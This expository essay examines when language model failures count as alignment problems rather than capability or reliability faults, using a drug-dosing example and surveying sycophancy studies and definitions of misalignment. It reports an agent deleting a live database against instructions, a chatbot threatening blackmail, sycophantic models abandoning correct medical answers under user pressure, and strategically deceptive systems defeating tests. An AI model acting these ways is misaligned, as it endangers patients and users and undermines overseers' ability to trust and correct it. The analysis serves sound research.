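# When a language model's behaviour counts as an alignment problem

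## Background: capability, reliability and alignment in language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. People treat some of its errors as ordinary software faults and others as alignment problems, which roughly means that the model is able to do what people want but uses that ability for something else. Researchers disagree about which errors belong in which category.

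Suppose current guidance for a drug sets the dose at 15 mg per kg of body weight, while an older edition set it at 20. A user tries four systems to find the dose for a 70 kg adult, which is 15 × 70, or 1,050 mg. The user multiplies 15 by 70 on a calculator and gets 1,050. A hospital database uses an outdated table that lists 20 mg per kg, and returns 1,400 mg. One language model never learned the rate for this drug; it produces a plausible rate of 20 and also answers 1,400 mg. Another language model gives 15 mg per kg whenever someone asks neutrally, but this user has added that the rate is surely 20, so the model repeats that figure and answers 1,400 mg.

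A patient who takes 1,400 mg is in the same danger wherever the figure came from, but the faults behind it may differ in kind. The database holds an outdated record. One model (the uninformed model) never learned the rate, while the other (the deferential model) learned it but repeats the user's figure instead.

Some language models shift towards what the user seems to believe, at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 50 drugs from a set whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. They asked the models for text that treated the two names as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases. Llama3-70B, the most resistant of the five models, refused in 21.

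*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five more recent models. Half of the design included only conversations in which the model first answered a medical question correctly and the user then contradicted it with a false claim. The models switched to the false claim in 6.99% of these conversations, ranging from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a DeepSeek model.

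*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms, and nine models adopted that diagnosis 23.2% of the time on average. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. These figures are harder to interpret because many of the cases are difficult enough that the model's opening diagnosis may have been a shaky guess. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the same conversations, more often than not to one the patient had never proposed. Some of the changes reflect deference to the patient's belief, but others may have happened because the model did not know the right diagnosis to begin with.

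### How developers build a language model

Developers first pretrain a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. It minimises the average loss, where the loss for each token is −log p(next token | the tokens before it). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token the network gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one it gave 0.01. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if most of the documents that mention a drug give the old rate, the network gets a lower average loss by predicting the old rate.

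This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model can be very capable but awkward to use. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the history of the term, gives the example of GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 did not follow instructions, but it could translate if given a cleverly built prompt. If a user typed a list that paired "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange" and ended with "Apple", they could expect the model to continue with "Pomme". Getting a model to use its capabilities, through prompting, examples or further training, is called elicitation.

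The next stage, post-training, usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses developers want. The model learns from these with the same next-token formula, and then from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see several responses to one prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass its tests, the check can supply the reward without human judgment.

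As Raschka points out in *What does it mean to align an LLM*, all of these methods change the probabilities of tokens. None of them installs a rule that is certain to apply in every context. The feedback can also be wrong. Reviewers may lack the expertise to verify a technical answer and may prefer a well-written wrong answer to a plainly written correct one. Raschka lists sycophancy as one result of such imperfect targets. The deferential model plausibly learned the correct figure, 15 mg per kg, in pretraining, and feedback then made agreeing with the user more probable than giving that figure. Training after pretraining can add abilities as well as shape aims, since demonstrations can teach new procedures and training on checkable answers improves problem solving.

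An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a store of notes, and shows it the result of each action so it can choose the next. As a chatbot, the deferential model misleads a reader who may still check the number, but as an agent with access to a hospital's ordering system, it could place the order itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. From these facts alone, we can't tell whether the agent had lost track of the instruction or was still processing it and acted against it.

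### Capability, reliability and alignment

Capability is what a system could do on a task under some prompt, in some setting or after modest further training. A capability failure happens because the system could not have done what people wanted. The uninformed model fails in this way, at least until someone connects it to a drug reference. The deferential model's failure is of a different kind, because it gives the right rate when asked a neutral question.

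Reliability is how often a system does what its specification says under stated conditions. The specification is the written or implied statement of what the system should do. The deferential model's reliability depends heavily on the conditions. It is perfectly reliable on a test of neutral questions, but it may fail throughout a test where every user proposes a wrong rate.

Rabanser and colleagues use a broader notion of reliability, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. It includes whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it withstands small changes in its surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how bad its failures are. An agent can get a high score for consistent outcomes even if it has little skill. If it succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², so an agent that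 always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The uninformed model would score 1 if it answered 20 mg per kg on every run. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. Their study does not cover value alignment.

Alignment is, roughly, a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with what people intend or value. This follows the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike distinguishes alignment from capability by saying that a system is capable if it could do the intended task and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. On this account, every failure is a capability problem, an alignment problem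 or both. The definition still leaves open whose intentions count. The deferential model, for example, gives the user the number the user proposed, but its developer and the patient presumably wanted the correct one.

### What depends on the label

Once the hospital has traced the 1,400 mg to its database, it updates the table. The remedy for the uninformed model is more training data or a live link to current guidance. The deferential model already has the rate, so more facts about drugs seem unlikely to help.

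Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they told the models that refusing was allowed and prompted them to recall the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 false requests and gave the right reason. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 false requests about common drugs, each paired with a clear refusal. On cancer drugs outside that set, its refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100 requests, and it also improved on questions about singers, writers and places. Examples about drugs cannot have taught the model singers' stage names, so the training must have changed how it used facts it already had. But part of the gain may be a general readiness to refuse. Only 79 of the 100 refusals gave the correct reason, and the fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests.

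A model's knowledge also affects how often it defers to false claims. Ping and colleagues placed the verified answer in the model's standing instructions for half of their trials. This cut the rate of giving in from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came with the question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user objected after the model had already answered correctly. Missing or weak knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the first kind of failure but little of the second. Similarly, Manoranjan and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Google's Gemma model accepted an invented disease in 50.0% of conversations, while a version with extra medical training still did so in 26.2%.

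When nobody knows under which conditions a fault appears, the natural response is to test more. In trials by Ping and colleagues, the odds that a model would abandon a correct answer were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. A hospital that had tested its assistant only with patients' questions would have underestimated how often it abandons correct answers when doctors use it.

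Sometimes the specification itself is at fault. A physician who gives a rate of 20 mg per kg may have read a newer guideline than any in the training data, and someone has to decide whether the model should then accept the figure, question it or give both. Until they do, trainers and testers have no target. Engineers separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, adopts both terms and lists the prevention of sycophancy as work for specification and validation. (A calculator's specification is arithmetic, which is one reason its faults seldom raise the issue.)

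### Wide and narrow senses of "alignment"

Much of this confusion arises because "alignment" has more than one meaning. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it originally meant getting an AI to want what its users want. After GPT-3, it came to mean getting language models to do what people want, and a model can fail at that simply because it lacks the ability.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three current senses of "alignment". In the widest sense, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect, so the uninformed model is as misaligned as the deferential one. A social sense concerns systems whose use creates or worsens harmful trends, even if they work exactly as their designers wished, such as a recommender system that maximises clicks and polarises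 its audience. The narrowest sense concerns systems that optimise for undesirable effects in the world, with a takeover by AI as the central worry. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this sense, around 2016.

People who use "alignment" in these different senses can reach opposite conclusions about the same method. Someone who uses the word broadly will welcome any method that reduces hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but someone worried about AI takeover may object, as Jha and colleagues note, that the method makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

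Both usages appear in recent research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten "alignment failures", including hallucination, social bias and privacy breaches as well as deception and sycophancy. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies confident wrong answers that come without any warning sign. It follows the narrow usage and does not count these answers as misalignment, because "the model is not gaming anything".

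Some authors use both senses of misalignment within a few paragraphs. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno first defines misalignment as any divergence from what developers or users intended, even a model advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Musheno then classes hallucinations as a reliability problem and is more concerned about models that conceal information or exploit loopholes in pursuit of an objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks similarly, listing fabricated information under "reliability challenges" and loss of control under a separate heading.

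Even with one definition of alignment fixed, an observer may be unable to tell whether a model's failure comes from a lack of capability or from misalignment. BlueDot Impact's introductory article *What is AI alignment?*, from an organisation that teaches AI safety, warns that this is especially true of language models, since it is often unclear what they are capable of. Leike compares the problem to a customer service call in which the representative does not answer the question, and the caller cannot tell whether the representative does not know the answer or has been told by the employer not to give it. Proposals for a sharper definition differ over whether the deciding factor is what the system is trying to do or what it knows.

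## Definitions that turn on what the system is trying to do or knows

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines an AI system A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He calls this intent alignment. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. Teaching the assistant more would make them better at the job but no more aligned, because Christiano's definition covers only their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

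Suppose the assistant buys apples for H because they believe H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, since they were trying to get whatever H wanted and were wrong only about what that was. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading of "trying to do what H wants". On the de re reading, the assistant would have to be trying to get oranges, the thing H actually wants. An aligned assistant would also decide whether to ask H first, based on how much the choice matters, how sure they are and how annoying the question would be.

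If the uninformed model is trying to help at all, it is aligned on this definition, because it is wrong about the drug in the way the assistant is wrong about fruit. The calculator and the database aren't trying to do anything, so the definition gives no verdict on them. (Christiano accepts this for very limited systems, such as one that can't recognise its operator.)

The deferential model is harder to classify, because at least three explanations fit its answer of 1,400 mg. It may have been aiming for the user's approval, which would make it misaligned. It may have read "the rate is surely 20" as an instruction to calculate with 20, and so misunderstood what the user wanted. Or it may have treated the user's confidence as evidence about the drug and concluded that the rate was 20. In the last two cases the model is aligned and has made an error, although a well-motivated assistant would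 probably have mentioned the figure of 15 with a patient's dose at stake.

Christiano preferred a narrow definition partly because he thought the problems it left out were less urgent and would need different techniques. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, who later led a Google DeepMind paper on the same subject, said the definition separated motivation (getting a system to try to do what people want) from competence (making it able to succeed). Researchers had more often defined the desired behaviour first and then looked for ways to optimise for it. Shah worried that even a small error in specifying that behaviour could lead to very bad outcomes once a powerful system optimised for it, whereas slightly imperfect motivation might do little damage. He also found it easy to imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not a person who could work out the ideal behaviour for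 his goals. He conceded that the distinction was informal and that little research had used it.

Wei Dai, another participant, thought the split might be useful but objected that it moved some crucial and urgent problems under "competence", which implied that they mattered less. Dai was mainly worried about human values. An AI that sincerely wants to help could give people new powers faster than their moral judgment can adapt, or offer them entertainment they can't resist. It could also respond to a request for advice with a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition, these would all be errors by an aligned system.

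Christiano conceded part of this, replying that nobody should settle research priorities by choosing a definition, and that he shouldn't have given lesser urgency as a reason for his own definition. But he still wanted different names for different problems. Dai favoured a broader usage, in which alignment covers whatever it takes for advanced AI to produce good outcomes. Christiano asked whether that would include making AI better at predicting the world, and Dai said it would, at least for some important kinds of prediction. Christiano found it unacceptable for a definition not to separate alignment from capability.

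He based his view that alignment was more urgent on rough estimates. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI would be clearly superhuman within roughly 20 years, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. Multiplying one third by 20% gives an expected loss of about 6.7% of that value, or about 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He thought that work on how society's values change might be a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

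Shah replied instead that a well-motivated system would probably realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible actions until they did. Dai answered that realising this is much easier than doing it. It is also hard to say which actions are irreversible in a way that matters without already knowing what matters. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AIs, which he thought would take a lot of competence. He was willing to keep the split without the ranking.

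Dai's objection seems to show that labelling a failure as one of motivation or competence is a poor guide to its urgency, because the uninformed model's error is just as dangerous to the patient as one that came from bad motives. The objection gives no reason to think that motivation and competence are the same thing.

### Doing worse than it could, or having the wrong objective

Jan Leike defines a system as aligned if it does the intended task as well as it could. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the system is trying to do, because it only compares what the system did with what it could have done. The examples in *What is the alignment problem?* include a company that sends unwanted promotional emails, a person who cuts in line and a computer that restarts without saving a file. Leike argues that ability is clearly not the problem in these cases, and that the people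 and systems "just decided not to" do what was wanted. One reader asked what it could mean for a computer system to decide, but the definition doesn't depend on that phrase.

The deferential model is therefore misaligned whichever of the three explanations is true, because it gives the right rate when someone asks neutrally. The uninformed model could not have given the right rate, so its error about the drug is a capability failure. Leike also counts implicit intentions, the things people want without saying so, and one of these is that a model shouldn't make things up. If the uninformed model could have said that it didn't know the rate, its failure to do so is also an alignment failure.

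One difficulty with this definition is that somebody has to prove what a system could have done. Leike cites the paper on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, as an attempt to do this. Another difficulty is that Leike's wording, taken literally, counts an occasional slip as an alignment failure, although most engineers would call it unreliability. For example, a model that multiplies 15 by 70 correctly 99 times out of 100 could presumably have got the remaining case right too.

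The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids this result by defining misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If a trading system loses money because it wrongly expected a share price to rise, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned, since it was still trying to make money. Carlsmith says that misaligned behaviour is typically competent, like an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. A slip in multiplication and the uninformed model's answer are both like the bad presentation. The deferential model is misaligned if agreement with the user has become one of its objectives.

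Carlsmith uses "unintended" rather than "unwanted" because designers don't want their systems to be incompetent either. He says he has no rigorous account of when a failure comes from the objectives, and he doubts that the line will always be deep or easy to draw. One reason for doubt, which a footnote credits to Christiano, is that whether an objective serves people well depends on the beliefs that go with it. Suppose the trading system wrongly believes that a falling share will rise. Its owner would then be better off if it were trying to lose money. Likewise, the patient would be safer if the uninformed model, convinced that the rate was 20, were trying to give too small a dose. In place of a rigorous account, Carlsmith relies on a common-sense reading of the combination of objectives and abilities that people have in mind. If the distinction proves unworkable, he suggests, researchers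 could stop talking about alignment and study unintended or catastrophic behaviour whatever its source.

He also calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to misaligned behaviour, and "practically aligned" if no input it will actually receive does so. In a clinic where everyone asks neutral questions, the deferential model is practically aligned. Once a confident doctor joins the staff, it no longer is, even though the model hasn't changed. Full alignment is very demanding, but it doesn't require a system to share all of its designer's values. A cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's politics, and a system could meet the standard by shutting down or asking for guidance whenever it received an input its designers hadn't planned for.

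### Knowingly causing harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. The paper divides the risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends and the developer does not. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when it gives an answer that it knows is false but that survives human checking. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing that the developer would not have intended the outcome. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single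 one is at fault.

The four areas overlap, but Shah and colleagues chose them because each calls for different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them. Testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on each action should deal with many of the remaining mistakes. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight and training, backed by security measures that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

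Under the short definitions, the uninformed model made a mistake and the deferential model is misaligned. But "knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. According to a footnote, it covers cases where the model has learned an "instinctive" bias, and cases where training has led the model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good and that the developer is wrong about it. The model also does not have to hide what it is doing. The next footnote narrows the definition by counting only the developer's intent, so most failures among many parties with conflicting interests are classed as structural risks.

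Later, the paper gives a fuller definition based on causes instead of knowledge. Behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system or its training process. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie outside the system. If a model jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the harm comes from a fact it had no access to, so the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

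The paper gives sycophancy as an example of misalignment. It cites an experiment in which users said whether they liked or disliked an argument before asking for comments, and the model's assessment matched the user's view 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest two possible intrinsic reasons. Human raters may have rewarded answers that agreed with them, and part of the model may infer the user's feelings, which then influence the assessment. Either would explain the model's deference without requiring us to decide whether it wanted approval.

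The fuller definition is less clear about the uninformed model, because Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons. If the model answers 20 because most of its training documents used the older edition, the cause lies in the training process and the designers would not endorse it. Read literally, the definition then counts the answer as misaligned, though it also looks like a standard case of missing information. A similar problem affects one of the paper's examples of a mistake, in which an AI system failed to recognise a sarcastic suggestion and advised people to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. If a probe showed that the system had registered the sarcasm, the same advice would presumably count as misalignment.

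"Knowing" here no longer requires anything like awareness. A loan system that marks down applicants from minority groups "knows" about the bias in the paper's sense even if nothing in it represents the bias as wrong. This lets researchers, in principle, check for misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, whereas they have to look at the wider situation to recognise a mistake like the funeral joke. But the category now includes faults that need quite different treatment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also from Google DeepMind, exclude sycophancy from the strategic deception they want to detect. They expect ordinary behavioural tests to reveal sycophancy and changes to standard post-training to reduce it, while a strategically deceptive system might try to defeat both.

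### Wider definitions in policy documents

The wide definition in the CSIS guide covers even the advice to walk to the car wash. Under that definition, both language models are misaligned, and the hospital database would be too if it were an AI system. Shah and colleagues would probably call the car-wash advice a mistake. The funeral joke went wrong because the model lacked a fact, but in the car-wash case the user supplied the relevant fact and the model failed to see what followed from it, which suggests a lack of capability.

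After this broad definition, the guide arranges failures along a spectrum. Ordinary errors are at one end, and the loopholes and concealment that concern Musheno more are in the middle. At the far end would be lasting objectives incompatible with human safety or control, which the guide notes no study has shown in a deployed model. The guide calls for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help develop common templates for reporting misaligned behaviour. A template based on the guide's opening definition would collect every wrong answer an AI system gives. The spectrum would be more useful for reporting, but whoever files a report would have to know why the model failed.

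The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate headings for reliability and loss of control, but the line between them depends on how severe the outcome is and whether people can recover from it. Outdated information about events comes under reliability, which fits the case of the uninformed model. Misalignment appears in the section on loss of control, which is about scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. The report distinguishes these scenarios from current cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, for which it refers readers to the reliability section. A small failure caused by a bad objective has no obvious place in either section.

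The report's wording for misalignment also varies. In one passage a misaligned system has goals that conflict with people's intentions, while in another it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with them. The glossary adds that the system uses its capabilities to do so, which would exclude the uninformed model. But the report also describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, and calls it misaligned in the sense that it "produced outputs no one intended". That sense would include the uninformed model, since nobody intended its 1,400 mg either. So the report's two headings don't provide a test for telling a reliability problem from an alignment problem.

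### Whose intentions count

The definitions differ on whose wishes count. Christiano's refers to the operator, Carlsmith's to the designers, Shah and colleagues' to the developer, and Leike's to whoever wanted the task done. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A reader of Leike's essay objected that the systems in his examples are perfectly aligned with somebody else; the promotional email, for example, does what the company that sent it wanted.

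Whether a behaviour counts as misaligned can depend on whose intentions the definition uses. Suppose a company finds that users return more often to a model that agrees with them, and trains it to do so. If that model repeats a user's false dosing rate, it is doing what its developer intended, so it is not misaligned under the short definition given by Shah and colleagues. The behaviour is not misuse either, because the user meant no harm, yet the patient is at the same risk as before. Using the user's intentions instead also leaves a problem, because this user wants a safe dose but believes that the rate is 20, and a model that acts on that belief will not give the user a safe dose.

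Sometimes the designers had no intention about how the system should behave in a situation. Carlsmith asks whether designers intended a robot's reaction to an asteroid impact if they never considered asteroids. A more ordinary example is the case of the doctor who cites a guideline newer than the model's training data. In such cases, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the designers would have wanted the behaviour.

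Developers expect some failures that they don't want. From trials like those of Ping and colleagues, a developer can learn how often a model abandons correct answers under pressure. A developer who knows this and releases the model anyway has foreseen the failures and arguably accepted them. Carlsmith classes comparable cases as unintended, while admitting that this isn't especially principled. It seems the better choice, because if foreseen failures counted as intended, a developer could make a model count as aligned just by publishing its error rate.

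People can resolve many of these disagreements by saying whose intentions or interests they mean. For example, "misaligned with the developer's intentions" and "misaligned with the patient's interests" are both clear enough to investigate.

### Whether a language model can try or know

Naming a party doesn't help if language models can't try to do things or know things. Christiano raises part of this problem himself. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people spend their lives trying to maximise it. Similarly, developers may have rewarded a model for pleasing raters without giving it the goal of pleasing anyone.

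*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of seeing AI systems as human, is sceptical of the whole vocabulary of trying and knowing. It discusses a theory on which words refer to things in the world because of the function they serve, so that a language model's words may refer too. The paper objects that this would be a fact about the words and would not show that the model means anything by them. It concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more sympathetic. They consider internal representations and dispositions to act separately, and argue that models meet key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation.

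Researchers can set much of this dispute aside by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires and seeing how well that predicts its behaviour. In Smith and colleagues' version, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it makes its behaviour predictable, and its goals are the desires that best predict its behaviour. The system doesn't need to be conscious or to store the belief as a sentence. Programmers already reason like this when they say that a model "thinks" they are using one software tool when they are using another, and fix the problem by adding a correction to the prompt.

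The attributions have to be simple, because with enough freedom some set of beliefs and desires will fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build this requirement into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions, and bets at stated odds. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16.

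For decisions with a stated threshold τ, such as "recommend the test if the chance of disease is above one third", they use the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number α is a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Take a model with z = 0.6 and no leaning, so that α is 0. Its belief corresponds to odds of 1.5 and the threshold to odds of 0.5, a ratio of 3. If β is 1, the odds of a yes are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If β is 4, they are 3⁴ or 81 to 1, which is nearly 99%. A high β therefore describes a model that acts almost whenever its belief passes the threshold.

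The most capable models behaved much like this. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction and whole subject areas that were not used to fit the formula.

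This is good evidence that "knowing", in the predictive sense, applies to strong models on yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence about "trying", because many of the prompts told the model which threshold or payoff to use. The experimenters had largely supplied the goal and only had to infer the belief. According to Smith and colleagues, an observer who knows any two of beliefs, desires and actions can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. An animal's desires are seldom in doubt, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. With a language model, an observer often knows neither the beliefs nor the desires.

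A model's beliefs can also change while someone is investigating them. Smith and colleagues point out that changing the prompt may lead a model to say something it believes is false, but may also change what it believes or make it play a role. A person's actions can expose a lie, but when a chatbot only produces text, investigators have little except more text to compare with its statements. Smith and colleagues expect agents to be easier to study, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

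Some apparent goals may also be only reflexes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining even when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

A similar test might help with the deferential model. It may aim to agree with the user, or it may aim to give the right dose but put too much weight on what users tell it. Both hypotheses predict that it will answer 15 when asked neutrally and 20 when the user insists. Both also fit the finding by Ping and colleagues that models give way more often to users who claim to be physicians, since a physician's word is better evidence and a model may also be more inclined to please a physician. Their predictions differ if the user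 pastes in a note from another doctor giving the figure of 20 but says they suspect the figure is wrong. A model that aims to agree should now drop the 20, while one that overrates medical authority should be more inclined to keep it. A trained reflex might produce either pattern, so a single test would not settle the matter. Researchers in what some call model forensics run series of such tests to find out why a model behaved as it did.

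## Comparisons with calculators, search engines and Go programs

Nobody runs tests of this kind on calculators. When a calculator gives a wrong answer, an engineer looks for a worn key or a faulty circuit and doesn't ask what the calculator was aiming at. If that question makes sense for language models, they should have some feature that calculators and similar machines lack.

Superhuman ability does not make a system's faults alignment problems. A calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described a prototype of Google that covered at least 24 million pages, far more than any librarian could read. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays moves that the best human players might not recognise as good. People treat the faults of all three as ordinary engineering problems. A system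 can also raise questions about alignment without being superhuman, as GPT-3 did when it failed to follow simple instructions.

Alignment researchers sometimes use the more cautious term "narrowly superhuman" for models that could outperform some group of people at one particular task. GPT-3, for example, had learned from a huge amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, so it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to continue a question as one of those strangers might. This case differs from the calculator in that health advice has no answer key, GPT-3 had knowledge that it didn't use, and the person asking may be unable to judge the reply. GPT-3 was also a trained network whose inner workings nobody understood in detail.

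### Goals and known structure

When GPT-3 came out in 2020, much of the existing research on alignment concerned systems with goals. Researchers often described these goals as utility functions, which give each outcome a number that the system tries to maximize. GPT-3 only predicted text, and some readers wondered why the research should apply to it. One reply compared GPT-3 with a graphing calculator. Programmers write each of the calculator's procedures and know how they will improve it, so they can be confident that it has no goals and no model of the world. GPT-3's developers knew only that training had reinforced correct predictions of the next word. GPT-3 might have contained a detailed model of the world, or even goals, and a larger successor was more likely to.

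This reply combines having goals with having a structure that people understand, but the two need not go together. A thermostat has a very simple goal, keeping a room at a set temperature, and anyone can learn how it works. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, places the thermostat at one end of a spectrum. A cleverer version might also control the windows. At the far end, a system might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace also imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for another way to do so if the usual one stopped working.

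A thermostat that overheats a room just needs repair, so if a thermostat has a goal, having a goal can't be what makes a fault an alignment problem. A stricter standard would require the system to find new ways to reach its goal. Many language-model agents can do this, but the deferential model doesn't have to, because the patient still gets 1,400 mg if the model repeats the user's figure out of habit.

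The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* applies a strict standard to game programs. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's behaviour very well among legal moves. The description fails outside that narrow domain, because the program doesn't protest when an opponent cheats, lay traps for weaker players or look for more games to win. In the discussion below the post, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, said such programs are safe for a different reason, which is that their range of outputs is small enough for people to list every output in advance and confirm that none is dangerous.

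A Go program has at most 362 possible outputs on any turn, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible answers that are 50 tokens long, which is too many to inspect. The number of possible outputs greatly affects how much harm a system could do, but it is less useful for classifying a particular fault. If the hospital restricted the deferential model to two answers, 1,050 mg and 1,400 mg, the model would still defer. Inspecting both answers in advance wouldn't help, because 1,400 mg is the correct dose for a patient who weighs about 93 kg.

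The post's defender replied that the narrowness of the training mattered more than the number of outputs. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaGo learns almost nothing about its opponent from the moves on the board, whereas GPT-4o learned to win users' approval through sycophancy. This difference is real, because a model can defer to a user only if it can detect what the user believes, which a calculator or a Go program cannot do. But the uninformed model can also detect the user's beliefs, and its wrong answer about the drug still comes from ignorance.

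Some people hoped that advanced AI could do without goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting this possibility. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow, change or ignore that route. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. In his description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. The tool then reports A and its likely consequences, while the agent carries A out.

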